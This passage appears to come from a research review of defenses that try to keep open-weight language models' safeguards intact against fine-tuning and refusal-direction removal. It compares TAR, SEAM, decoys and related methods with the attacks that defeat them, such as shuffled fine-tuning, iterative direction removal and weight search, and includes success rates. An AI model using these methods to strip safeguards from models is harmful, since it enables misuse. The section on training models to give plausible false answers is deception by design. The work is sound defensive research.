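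People with little skill or hardware are the most likely to fall into that gap. Training a model takes more memory than running it, even with low-rank adapters, which reduce the difference. But these people seldom have to attack a model themselves. Casper and colleagues report that others have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Someone who would otherwise download a copy with its refusal direction removed could download one of these instead. Steering therefore gives unskilled attackers an advantage mainly before anyone has shared a modified copy of a new model.

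The difference in hardware is greatest for the largest models, which few people can run. Direction removal might let a group strip the safeguards from a model that it can barely run and could not afford to train. Once a better-equipped group shares a fine-tuned version, that advantage disappears as well. This part of the argument relies on the cost of the attacks, because none of these experiments measured how many people a higher cost would deter.

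The argument also assumes that fine-tuning works. Suppose a developer hardened a model so that fine-tuning it cost $20,000 instead of $200. If direction removal still cost $5, an attacker would use that instead. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two defenses against harmful fine-tuning. On one benchmark, direction removal raised the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 2% to 73% with one defense and from 5% to 26% with the other.

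Those figures favor the attacker, because the researchers counted a request as a success if any of 96 edits produced a harmful answer. They still show that a model can resist the training its developer prepared for but remain vulnerable to a simpler edit. Easy steering matters much more in such a model, since it may be the easiest way to attack it. Kuo and colleagues also note that earlier work had broken these defenses with small changes to the fine-tuning, so direction removal was not the only attack that worked against either one.

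Developers can also harden a model against direction removal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3 8B that learned to avoid harmful answers without learning to refuse. When asked how to make a bomb, it gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Because the model rarely refuses, common attacks on the refusal direction have little to remove.

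Limited evidence suggests that removing the refusal direction would not be enough to make fine-tuning difficult. Che and colleagues tested unlearned models whose safeguards did not depend on refusal, and brief fine-tuning undid most of those safeguards. These models all derive from one small model, but the results weigh against one objection to comparing steering with fine-tuning. The objection is that fine-tuning may be easy only because refusal depends on the same direction that steering exploits, in which case a model without that direction would resist both attacks.

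For most current open-weight models, then, easy steering saves attackers some money and effort but lets them do little that fine-tuning does not. It matters least for the most serious misuse, in which the attacker wants to add skills the model lacks, because adding them requires training anyway. It would matter most in a model that could withstand fine-tuning.

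## Can training make safeguards survive fine-tuning?

Researchers have tried two main ways to make a model's safeguards withstand fine-tuning. One is to simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights until the attacks stop working. The other is to arrange the weights so that harmful fine-tuning also ruins the model's other abilities. Developers have reported that these defenses strongly resist fine-tuning, but outside testers have usually found much less resistance.

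### Making misuse cost more than starting over

In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) assumed that attackers would eventually get hold of powerful weights, through open releases or leaks. They proposed task blocking, which aims to make adapting a model to a harmful task require so many training examples or so much computing that an attacker would do better to start from scratch. The model should remain useful for everything else.

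Researchers tested this on a small BERT-style model, an early type of language model that classifies text rather than writing it. They wanted to stop people from training it to identify gender while leaving it able to identify professions. They largely succeeded by simulating an attacker's training and preparing the model for it. Standard methods of training a model against an unwanted task did little.

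### How TAR simulates an attacker

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to a modern chat model, Llama 3 8B. Its method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), was mainly meant to keep knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons out of the model even after someone fine-tuned it on related material.

TAR starts with an ordinary safeguard, which pushes the model's activations for hazardous text toward random vectors. Fine-tuning can easily undo that safeguard, so TAR then trains the model with two nested loops.

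The inner loop simulates the attacker. It copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps, where a step is one update to the weights based on one batch of examples. The outer loop acts for the defender. It measures how well the attacked copy handles hazardous text, adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less, and throws the copy away. Tamirisa and colleagues ran the outer loop 750 times, aiming to minimize

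λ₁ × average of L_tamper(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the original weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. L_tamper is high when the attack succeeds. L_retain is high when the original model predicts ordinary text badly, or when its residual stream on that text has drifted from its earlier values. The two λs set the balance between resistance and utility.

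Calculating the best adjustment exactly requires tracing how a small change in the starting weights carries through all 64 updates, which takes too much computation for a model of this size. TAR approximates the adjustment by treating a change in the starting weights as changing the attacked weights by the same amount.

Suppose a model has a single weight with a value of 2, and a simulated attack moves it to 5. At 5, L_tamper has a slope of 3, so a lower value would be safer. At 2, L_retain has a slope of −1, so a higher value would be more useful. If both λs are 1 and the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, is 0.1, the new starting value is

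2 − 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 1.8

The next simulated attack starts from 1.8.

The choice of L_tamper made a large difference. Henderson and colleagues had tried to make the attacker's own loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this, the loss shot up during the first few steps of the attack and then quickly fell again. They got better results by maximizing the entropy of the attacked copy's predictions:

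H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where each p is the probability of one possible next token. With four possible tokens, entropy reaches its maximum of 1.39 when each has a probability of 0.25. It is only 0.17 when one token has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. A model with maximum entropy on hazardous text is guessing at random. With this version of L_tamper, the simulated attacks eventually stopped making progress at any point in their 64 steps.

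### What TAR achieved in its developers' tests

Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked the finished model in up to 26 ways, with a default of 500 steps per attack. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, where random guessing scores 25%. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU, excluding subjects closely related to that knowledge.

| Subject | Undefended model | Best rival defense, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | MMLU, undefended → TAR |
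|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

On average, the attacks restored most of the lost knowledge under the other defenses but very little under TAR. Nearly all of TAR's resistance came from training against simulated attacks. With only the initial safeguard, average biosecurity accuracy after the attacks was 61.6%.

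However, the protection depended on which attacks the developers had simulated. An earlier version had failed against attackers who fine-tuned the model on harmless text before hazardous text, which brought biosecurity accuracy back to 58.7%. Adding that sequence to the simulations cut the figure to 29.7%. Developers can therefore patch a weakness they know about, but attackers can still look for others.

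TAR also lowered MMLU scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary Llama model. Using TAR for refusals also lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3.

Failed attacks on TAR tended to leave the model bad at ordinary tasks too. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this the attacker's problem but acknowledge that it could also affect an innocent user whose training data contained some hazardous text.

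### Making harmful training destructive

A defense called SEAM is designed to cause that side effect. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, argue that earlier defenses only delay an attacker, because training on harmful examples still pushes the model toward harmful behavior. SEAM tries to make each step of that training also reduce the model's general competence.

It does this through gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient of the loss on benign ones. A harmful training step with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηg_h, which changes the benign loss by about

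−η (g_h · g_b)

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the benign loss rises.

Consider a model with two weights, where g_h = (3, 4) and η = 0.1. A harmful step changes the weights by (−0.3, −0.4) and lowers the harmful loss by 2.5. Its effect on the benign loss depends on g_b:

| Benign gradient | Cosine similarity to g_h | Change in harmful loss | Change in benign loss |
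|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −3) | 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| (0, −5) | −0.8 | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | −2.5 | +2.5 |

In the top row, the attacker gets a harmful model that keeps its other abilities. In the bottom row, the model gets worse at ordinary tasks as fast as it gets better at harmful ones.

SEAM therefore adds the cosine similarity of the two gradients to the training loss, which pushes it toward −1:

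loss = L_unlearn + α L_refuse + β cos(g_h, g_b)

L_unlearn makes harmful answers less likely, so an attack needs more steps and damages the model more in the process. L_refuse trains the model to refuse the same requests, which also keeps the unlearning from ruining the model. Wang and colleagues found that removing the cosine term stopped attacks from damaging the model's general abilities, and that removing L_refuse left the model guessing almost at random before any attack.

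An attacker might respond by mixing in benign examples to repair the damage. If the two gradients are exactly opposite and equally long, they cancel and training stalls. But in the middle row of the table they add up to (3, −1), and a step against that sum lowers both losses by 0.5, so the attacker makes progress at a fifth of the original speed and does no damage. Some direction always lowers both losses unless the gradients are exactly opposite. The gradients also change as the weights move, so even if they start out opposite, they may not stay that way.

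Wang and colleagues tested SEAM mainly on Llama 2 7B. The defense lowered the model's average score on four general benchmarks only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model remained about as easy to fine-tune for harmless tasks. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model's harmfulness score rose above 10% while its benchmark average stayed above 30%. None of their main attacks succeeded. Weak attacks left the model harmless, and the strongest pushed its benchmark average below 30%.

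When a fifth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful and the rest benign, the harmfulness score reached 76.6% for the undefended model but only 9.5% for the defended one, which kept its general abilities.

The defense was slightly weaker against attacks that used kinds of harm SEAM's training had not covered. The mildest of these attacks raised harmfulness to 11.7%, compared with 27.1% for the undefended model, and left the benchmark average at 49.7%, which just meets the paper's standard for success. A determined attacker would want to add a harmful skill while preserving the model's other abilities, and Wang and colleagues leave attacks designed specifically to do this to future work.

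### Small changes that reversed the verdict

Developers who test their own defense also choose the attacks. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined how much that choice matters, using the models that TAR's developers had released. The first version of the TAR paper reported results for 28 attacks and claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

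Qi and colleagues began by repeating three of the original biosecurity attacks with the original code, changing only the order of the training examples, which they shuffled for each run. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third restored accuracy only to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times and got some similar results, but the best run of every attack exceeded 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

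An attacker can fine-tune a model several times and keep the best run. If an attack works one time in five, ten independent tries have an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A defense that stops most attempts therefore offers little security against someone who can keep trying.

Using different training software also made the attacks more reliable. They had been less reliable before apparently because TAR caused enormous gradients in the first few steps of fine-tuning, which changed the weights so much that the model often failed to recover. When Qi and colleagues made a modest change to the training schedule to avoid this, the attack worked consistently. TAR may thus have made fine-tuning unstable without making the hazardous knowledge much harder to retrieve.

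Fine-tuning on biology text that TAR was supposed to leave alone restored much of the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions, so the knowledge was still there. Even without fine-tuning, the first released model's accuracy rose from about 25% to more than 45% when the testers asked the questions in its normal chat format and read its full answers, instead of checking only which answer letter it rated most likely. A second release fixed this problem but was overcautious about harmless biology questions. Such results are one reason other researchers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

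Qi and colleagues found similar problems with RepNoise, a defense that pushes a model's internal representations of harmful material toward random noise. Its developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. When Qi's team shuffled the data, the best attacks at two of the three learning rates they tested made the model about as harmful as the undefended one. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples also undid much of the protection.

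Averaging results across attacks can hide such failures. TAR's headline figure was an average over all 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. Two attacks used low-rank adapters, and these largely broke the defense in the developers' own results. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two restored it to 70%, the average would be about 28%, which would look like near-total success even though an attacker needs only one of those two.

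Tamirisa and colleagues found a fault in their training software. It had not varied the order of the examples as they had specified, so the test attacks had presented data in orders already used in TAR's training. After they fixed the fault, the results of 1,000-step attacks varied widely, but the defense still held for about 500 steps in nearly all their tests. In the final version of the paper, they claim resistance to "hundreds" of steps.

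### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

By 2026 researchers had proposed dozens of defenses and tested most of them in different ways. *TamperBench* ran a common set of tests on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had already hardened, including TAR's released model.

Two of the nine attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless data to represent accidents, six used harmful data, and one disturbed the model's activations as it ran. For each combination of model and attack, the researchers ran 40 trials to search for the most damaging settings, about 7,500 trials in all. This addressed a central weakness in the earlier evaluations, where a defense could pass just because the tester had chosen poor settings for the attack.

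The researchers scored answers to harmful requests with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1. They counted only attacks that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10% of its original value. Without that limit, the fine-tuning that gave Qwen3 8B its highest harmfulness score cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%.

All 21 models had worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74. For undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. The most damaging attack on 14 of the models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples that include a jailbreak. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data was nearly as effective, averaging 0.82 compared with 0.84. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised harmfulness, though by less.

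Larger models were not more resistant to fine-tuning either. In a smaller set of tests, fine-tuning with low-rank adapters brought Llama 3 70B to 0.93 and Qwen3 32B to 0.86, compared with 0.83 and 0.81 for their 8-billion-parameter versions.

TAR did best of the five hardened models, reducing the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any attack, TAR's model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of the gap arose because it often didn't follow the requested answer format, but a more lenient grader raised its score only to 0.24. StrongREJECT also rewards specific and convincing answers, so some of the apparent safety may come from the model being less capable.

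The hardened model that lost the least utility used a method called CRL. Its MMLU-Pro score stayed at about 0.45, but its worst-case harmfulness was 0.87. It did better against fine-tuning on harmless data, with an average harmfulness of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model.

### Tuning the defenses as well as the attacks

A released model may not show a defense at its best, so *TamperBench* also applied seven defenses from scratch to Qwen3 8B and to the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving utility. TAR lowered the average score across malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama chat model but had no effect on the other two. Two other defenses cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.1, and attackers could still make those models harmful.

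The benchmark did not test SEAM, but it tested SDD, a related defense meant to make a model's answers worse if someone fine-tunes it to be harmful. On the Llama chat model and Qwen3 8B, average harmfulness with SDD was within 0.04 of the undefended level. This gives some reason to doubt that self-destruction works better than simulated attacks. However, SDD works differently from SEAM, which has not yet been tested with a search this thorough.

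Several of the defenses had been designed for weaker attackers, so the researchers created a weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and with only 2% harmful examples. They then searched for the settings that worked best against it for two defenses, a version of TAR and Booster, which looks for weights that are hard to change through harmful fine-tuning.

| Model and tuned defense | Harmfulness after the weakened attack |
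|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Booster | 0.56 → 0.07 |
| Llama 3 8B base, Booster | 0.56 → 0.41 |
| Llama 3 8B chat, TAR | 0.39 → 0.22 |

Tuning the defense usually reduced the loss of utility as well. But when the researchers went back to full-strength fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, harmfulness was at least 0.82 in every case.

### What "thousands of steps" means

Papers on tamper resistance usually report how many training steps a safeguard withstood. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, cited in *TamperBench*, developers often claim thousands or tens of thousands, while outside testers find that the best defenses last only several hundred steps.

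The outside tester's figure of 100 steps is a better guide to security than the developer's 5,000, because it means that at least one attack succeeded that quickly. The developer's figure means only that the attacks they tried had not succeeded by 5,000 steps, however many failed attacks they list.

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to recover biosecurity knowledge, using five different update sizes. At the smallest size, TAR prevented recovery throughout the run of about 500 steps. At the other four, accuracy returned to more than 60% after an average of 66 to 126 steps. ELM, an unlearning method, lasted 20 to 33 steps at the same four sizes. At those sizes, the attack took about three times as long against TAR as against ELM, which is an improvement but far short of the original claim.

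The number of steps is also a poor measure of how much computing fine-tuning takes. If each step takes two seconds, 100 steps take about three minutes and 5,000 take less than three hours. Real times depend on the model, the hardware and the number of examples in each batch, but even the original claim might have amounted to only an afternoon of computing for an 8-billion-parameter model.

Rosati and colleagues also studied whether a developer could make a model slower to fine-tune. Suppose the developer replaces a weight of 2 with two weights, 0.01 and 200, that the model multiplies together. The output stays the same, but adding 0.001 to the smaller weight changes the product by 0.2, 200 times as much as adding it to the original weight would have. Training then needs far smaller updates to stay stable, and if the two weights are extreme enough, those updates are too small to have any effect.

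Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, does something similar to whole matrices and provably slows ordinary fine-tuning. They also proved that an attacker who understands the change can restore fast training by enlarging the model, and that the enlargement needed grows only linearly. The proof covers a broad class of defenses that work by slowing training, so they conclude that lasting protection will need a different principle.

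### What a higher cost is worth

A defense that only makes attacks harder can still be useful. Qi and colleagues compare it to a burglary-resistant safe. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Someone may still be able to open the safe, but the buyer knows what protection to expect. A similar rating for a model would specify the attacker's methods, data and computing budget, and would be based on the most successful attack within those limits.

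An open-weight model is harder to protect than a safe, because an alarm or a guard can interrupt a burglar after 15 minutes, while someone who has downloaded a model can work on it undisturbed for months. Only one attacker has to succeed, since others can copy the modified model. Tamirisa and colleagues accept that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance.

How much a defense raises the cost of an attack also matters. If a defense tripled the steps in the $200 attack on Llama 2-Chat 70B and the cost rose in proportion, the attack would cost about $600. That might deter a casual user but not a funded group. It is also far below the standard that Henderson and colleagues set, since training a comparable model from scratch would cost millions of dollars.

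Skill may be a bigger obstacle for attackers than computing power, because finding the right attack on an unfamiliar defense takes expertise. But the forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out that attackers need less skill if they have an AI model that can do the engineering. Their main remaining obstacle is then the cost of running the model. Attackers can also avoid fine-tuning, as Kuo and colleagues did with direction removal, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that changing a model's prompts or activations is much cheaper than fine-tuning it.

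These defenses are more promising against accidents, because a careless user does not search for settings that defeat them. Fine-tuning by a company on customer conversations, a few of them harmful, is closer to *TamperBench*'s weakened attack than to its full-strength ones. Tuned Booster nearly eliminated the harm from the weakened attack in Qwen3 8B. The developer would still have to check how much the defense reduces each model's capabilities, since it lowered the Llama chat model's MMLU-Pro score by 0.08 even before fine-tuning.

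## Can refusal be made to survive removal of its direction?

Kuo and colleagues hardened copies of Llama 3.1 8B with two defenses against fine-tuning, SEAM and TAR, then attacked them by removing the refusal direction. On BeaverTails, a benchmark of harmful requests, the attack succeeded 73% of the time against SEAM, 26% against TAR and 85% against the ordinary model.

Those rates reflect the best of 96 edits for each request. Someone who can read all 96 answers and keep the best can achieve them, but someone sharing a single modified copy has to choose one edit. When the researchers chose the edit that worked best on a separate set of requests, the rate was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR.

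The figures for TAR are less certain, because the paper lists two results for the same full search. One gives TAR a rate of 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench, and the other gives 68% and 77%. A later comparison puts TAR at 83% on BeaverTails instead of 26%. TAR's model scored 47% on MMLU, compared with 68% for the ordinary model, so it may have given fewer harmful answers partly because it was less capable. SEAM clearly fails against this attack, but TAR's resistance could be anywhere from slight to considerable.

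### Why a defense can miss a simpler attack

Direction removal involves no training, so it doesn't trigger the damage that SEAM ties to harmful training, and it changes the weights in a way that TAR's simulated attacks didn't cover. SEAM also trains the model to refuse, which gives it a refusal direction that can be removed. Kuo and colleagues add that neither defense erases the harmful knowledge the model gained in its original training, so an attacker only has to get past the refusal.

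Hardening Llama 3.1 8B against direction removal alone also failed to protect it from fine-tuning. In the same researchers' tests, fine-tuning attacks succeeded 76.8% of the time on the hardened model, compared with 76.6% on the ordinary one.

Defenses against jailbreak prompts can also leave the direction in place. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) paired plain harmful requests with versions disguised as jailbreaks. They trained five reasoning models so that the disguised version produced the same activations as the plain one just before the model began to respond. They then trained a separate attacker model against each of the five. The attackers succeeded nearly 100% of the time without the defense and almost never against three of the defended models.

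One defended model refused even after the researchers replaced its reasoning with a compliant chain of thought. But they could still find a single direction that controlled refusal, and subtracting it made the model comply with jailbreaks again. The defense makes the model much harder to jailbreak through prompts alone, but anyone with the weights can still remove its refusal by subtracting that direction.

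### Training a model to refuse without the direction

The most direct response is to remove the direction during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, after finding that successful jailbreak prompts also pushed activations away from the refusal direction. Restoring the direction to its normal strength disabled most of those jailbreaks. Removing it during training could therefore simulate many attacks with little compute.

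Their method fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and removes the direction with probability p each time. It also trains on harmless requests with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything:

loss = −p log P(refusal | direction removed) − (1 − p) log P(refusal | direction intact) − log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

The refusal direction shifts as the weights change, so the method recomputes it every few steps.

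The toy model refuses when two numbers add up to 4 or more. Deleting either number lowers a harmful request's sum from 6 to 3, so the model answers it. Training the model to refuse in such cases could lower the threshold to 2.5. It would then refuse the harmful request with either number missing and still answer the harmless one, whose sum is 2.

The table shows how often direction removal succeeded against the three models that Yu and colleagues tested.

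| Model | Original | After ordinary refusal training | After training with the direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

The middle column shows that more refusal examples alone would not have been enough. MMLU scores fell by at most 0.7 points, and conversation scores by at most 0.26 on a ten-point scale. Mistral answered 88.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, down from 92.4%. In Yu and colleagues' examples, the hardened Llama still opened its answers in a friendly tone when they removed the direction, but then refused, so its refusal no longer depended entirely on the first few words.

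Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning, which simulates the weight edit during training. At each step, it finds the layer where removing the direction makes harmful answers most likely, then adjusts the original weights to make those answers less likely in the edited model. In Gemma 3 1B, this cut the success of direction removal from 93% to 49%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%. In Llama 3.1 8B, it cut success from 99% to 65%. Adding it to TAR gave the best combination, lowering the success of direction removal from 83% with TAR alone to 67%, and that of fine-tuning from 50% to 43%.

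Researchers disagree about whether to recompute the direction during training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes a similar method that computes the direction once and keeps it fixed, because recomputed directions were unstable and often stopped controlling refusal. Young cites a drop of about 95% in attack success with this kind of training.

These methods train a model to keep refusing after the removal of one direction at a time. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) goes further by training in rounds. Each round removes all the refusal directions found so far and trains the model to refuse in a new way. An attacker would then have to disable several mechanisms at once. But repeated removal risks damaging ordinary answers or teaching the model to refuse indiscriminately.

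### Spreading refusal over a longer answer

Another approach changes the refusals the model learns to write. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that short, formulaic refusals concentrate the signal in one direction. Labunets later made a similar argument about uniform openings. Abu Shairah and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 4,289 harmful requests paired with longer answers, each of which gave a neutral overview of the topic, explicitly refused the request and explained the refusal in ethical terms. Another 5,711 ordinary examples helped preserve the models' usefulness.

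They then computed candidate directions at every layer and at several tokens, and removed the one that reduced refusal most while keeping at least 70% of answers coherent.

| Model | Refusals after removal, original | Refusals after removal, hardened | Coherent answers after removal, hardened | MMLU, hardened, before → after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 89.1% | 46.4% → 41.8% |
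| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 98.7% | 65.0% → 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 59.6% → 54.4% |

The training itself lowered MMLU scores by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. The larger losses in the last column came from the attack, so they affect only the attacker's copy of the model. When removing a direction reduced refusal more, it also tended to do more damage, which suggests that refusal had become harder to separate from the model's other abilities.

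Measurements of the activations support this explanation. In the ordinary Qwen2.5 1.5B, removing the direction brought the average activations for harmful and harmless requests 38% closer together. In the hardened version it brought them only 13% closer, so the two kinds of request remained distinguishable inside the model.

The results are impressive for such a simple method, but they cover only three small models and an attacker who removes one direction. A judge model labeled the answers safe or unsafe, so the refusal rate may include some safe answers that aren't refusals. An overview meant to be neutral could also contain information useful to an attacker, which the refusal rate would not show.

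### Hiding the direction

Direction removal fails if the attacker removes the wrong direction. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) exploits this with an edit that needs no fine-tuning. The edit changes the matrices that write refusal-related signals to the residual stream so that they write small random vectors, called aliases, instead. It then adjusts the matrices in later layers that read from the stream so that they respond to an alias as they did to the original signal. The model still refuses, but the difference between its average activations is a less reliable guide to how it refuses.

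Truong measured refusal with a score in which higher numbers mean more refusal. After the direction was removed, aliases raised Llama 3 8B's score from 5.69 to 7.85, with little loss of utility. They raised Gemma 2 9B's from −16.0 to −1.3, still far below the untouched model's 7.1. Aliases also cut Gemma's accuracy on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K from 56.2% to 33.6%. The paper also reports low rates of harmful answers, but the rates were about as low for undefended models, so they were probably measured with the direction still in place.

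Decoys mislead the attacker more actively. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) repurposes a few neurons that contributed little to the model's output. Each neuron measures a, the activations' component along the refusal direction, and adds a large signal along a perpendicular direction. This decoy signal grows roughly with a² when a is large and positive, so harmful requests produce a much bigger decoy than harmless ones.

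In the earlier toy model, harmful requests averaged 6.4 along the refusal direction and harmless ones 1.4, a difference of 5. Decoys of strength a² would be about 41 and 2, a difference of 39. An attacker who subtracts one average from the other now gets a vector that points mostly at the decoy. Its cosine similarity to the true refusal direction is

5 / √(5² + 39²) ≈ 0.13

Deleting it takes less than 2% (0.13²) off anything that a later layer adds purely along the refusal direction.

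In Llama 3 8B, decoys optimized against a simulated attack cut the success rate of standard direction removal from 85.1% to 1.8%. Randomly chosen decoys cut it only to 72.3%. In five other model families, the success rate was between 66.5% and 90.7% without decoys and 8% or less with optimized ones. The optimized decoys lowered Llama's MMLU score from 68.1% to 66.8%, and the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests it answered fell from 94.8% to 91.6%. One optimization run took about two minutes on a single data-center processor.

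Both defenses depend on keeping the unprotected model secret. Truong writes that an attacker who has the original weights can use those instead, and Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't have them. Neither method can therefore protect Llama 3 itself, which anyone can already download. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that hosting platforms add decoys to the modified models people upload. But if such a model is based on Llama 3, an attacker might still be able to disable its refusals using the refusal direction from the public original.

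### Attackers who know about the defense

An attacker with the weights can also remove one direction, measure the activations again and remove the next. In the toy model with the lowered threshold, deleting the first number leaves (0, 3) for harmful requests and (0, 1) for harmless ones. The averages now differ only in the second number, so the attacker deletes that too, and the model answers every request.

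Muhamed and colleagues tried this on Llama 3 8B for up to eight rounds. They also ran an automated search that edits the weights directly, varying which direction it removes and how strongly it removes it at each layer. They compared decoys with several trained defenses, including circuit breakers and RepBend, which both fine-tune a model so that harmful material produces different internal activations.

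| Defense on Llama 3 8B | Success of standard removal | Highest success over eight rounds | Conversation score after eight rounds | Success of automated weight search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | — | — | 88.7% |
| Refusal feature adversarial training | 4.4% | 60% | 4.01 | 85.3% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 75% | 5.90 | 24.0% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 58% | 6.17 | 1.3% |
| Decoys | 1.8% | 65% | 5.82 | 18.0% |

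Every defense did very well against standard removal but failed more than half the time once the attacker kept re-estimating the direction. The attack does lower the model's conversation score, compared with 7.89 for the undefended model before any attack. The decoy row combines two versions of that defense. The version in the re-estimation test spreads the decoys over eight groups of neurons, which protects better against repeated removal but less well against a single removal.

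Refusal feature adversarial training, Yu and colleagues' method, gave almost no protection against the weight search. The copy tested here may not match theirs, because it answered only 60.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, while they reported 97.6% for their own. But the method was also unreliable when Muhamed's team applied it to other models. Standard removal still succeeded 57.6% of the time on Mistral 7B, compared with 21.1% in Yu and colleagues' tests.

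Muhamed's team also tested simpler disguises, such as rotating the refusal direction. Attackers who recomputed the direction on the defended model beat three of these 68–92% of the time. Decoys resisted this attack better because their strength varies with the request, while a fixed rotation is the same for every request. An attacker might instead look for the altered neurons and switch them off, but when the researchers tried this, it restored only some of the harmful answers. Recognizing those neurons requires the true refusal direction, and the decoys corrupt the estimate of it.

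The other defenses have faced weaker tests. Truong recomputed the direction after adding the aliases but tried only one attack, and says iterative searches might defeat the aliases. Abu Shairah and colleagues searched many directions without combining them. Kuo and colleagues tested abliteration-resistant tuning mainly against the kind of edit it simulates in training. High refusal rates in these studies therefore show that the defenses stop the standard attack, which may be all that most casual users attempt.

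### Removal that does not estimate a direction

Even the automated search in that comparison looks for directions to delete, but the optimization-based method that Young tested does not, so a decoy built to distort an average might not affect it much.

Young applied it only to ordinary releases, but the result for Gemma 4 31B suggests that a decoy may not protect refusal. The simplest direction-based edit failed on that model for lack of a useful direction, as it would against a successful decoy, but the optimization-based edit still removed nearly all refusals. Young notes that defenses built around an attacker's estimate of the direction may become less useful as attackers stop relying on one.

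The method doesn't work equally well on every model. Qwen3.8 27B still refused 40.4% of requests after Young's optimization-based edit, compared with 14.0% after the best direction-based edit. A public copy that someone else had edited with the same method refused 26.4%. Models hardened by training might also resist it, particularly if refusal has become entangled with their other abilities. Muhamed and colleagues suggest entanglement may be why RepBend withstood the weight search so well.

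### Hiding the lever or getting rid of it

Aliases and decoys make the refusal mechanism harder to find but leave it unchanged. Training with the direction missing adds backup mechanisms, each of which an attacker may also be able to remove. To eliminate this means of control altogether, a developer would have to make refusal depend on so much of the model that no edit could turn it off without ruining the model. Extended refusal and RepBend go partway, since attacks on them reduce the model's capability or fail under one kind of search. But eight rounds of removal still defeated RepBend 58% of the time and left a model that could hold a conversation.

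A developer could also accept that attackers will remove refusal and instead try to make the model's answers useless to them. *Fool's Gold* describes training a model to give false answers to hazardous requests once someone removes its refusals. The model writes these false answers for its training. Each keeps the topic, tone, format and length of a real answer but changes one element, such as a quantity or the order of the steps, so that the procedure fails. None contains a disclaimer or other sign that it is wrong.

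Unlike the other defenses, this one makes the attack appear to succeed. Attackers may accept a plausible wrong answer and stop, whereas they would know to keep trying after a refusal. A judge that checks only whether an answer is specific and convincing would also be fooled. But an attacker who knows about the defense can check answers against other sources, and someone with enough expertise might spot and correct the single false element in an otherwise accurate procedure.

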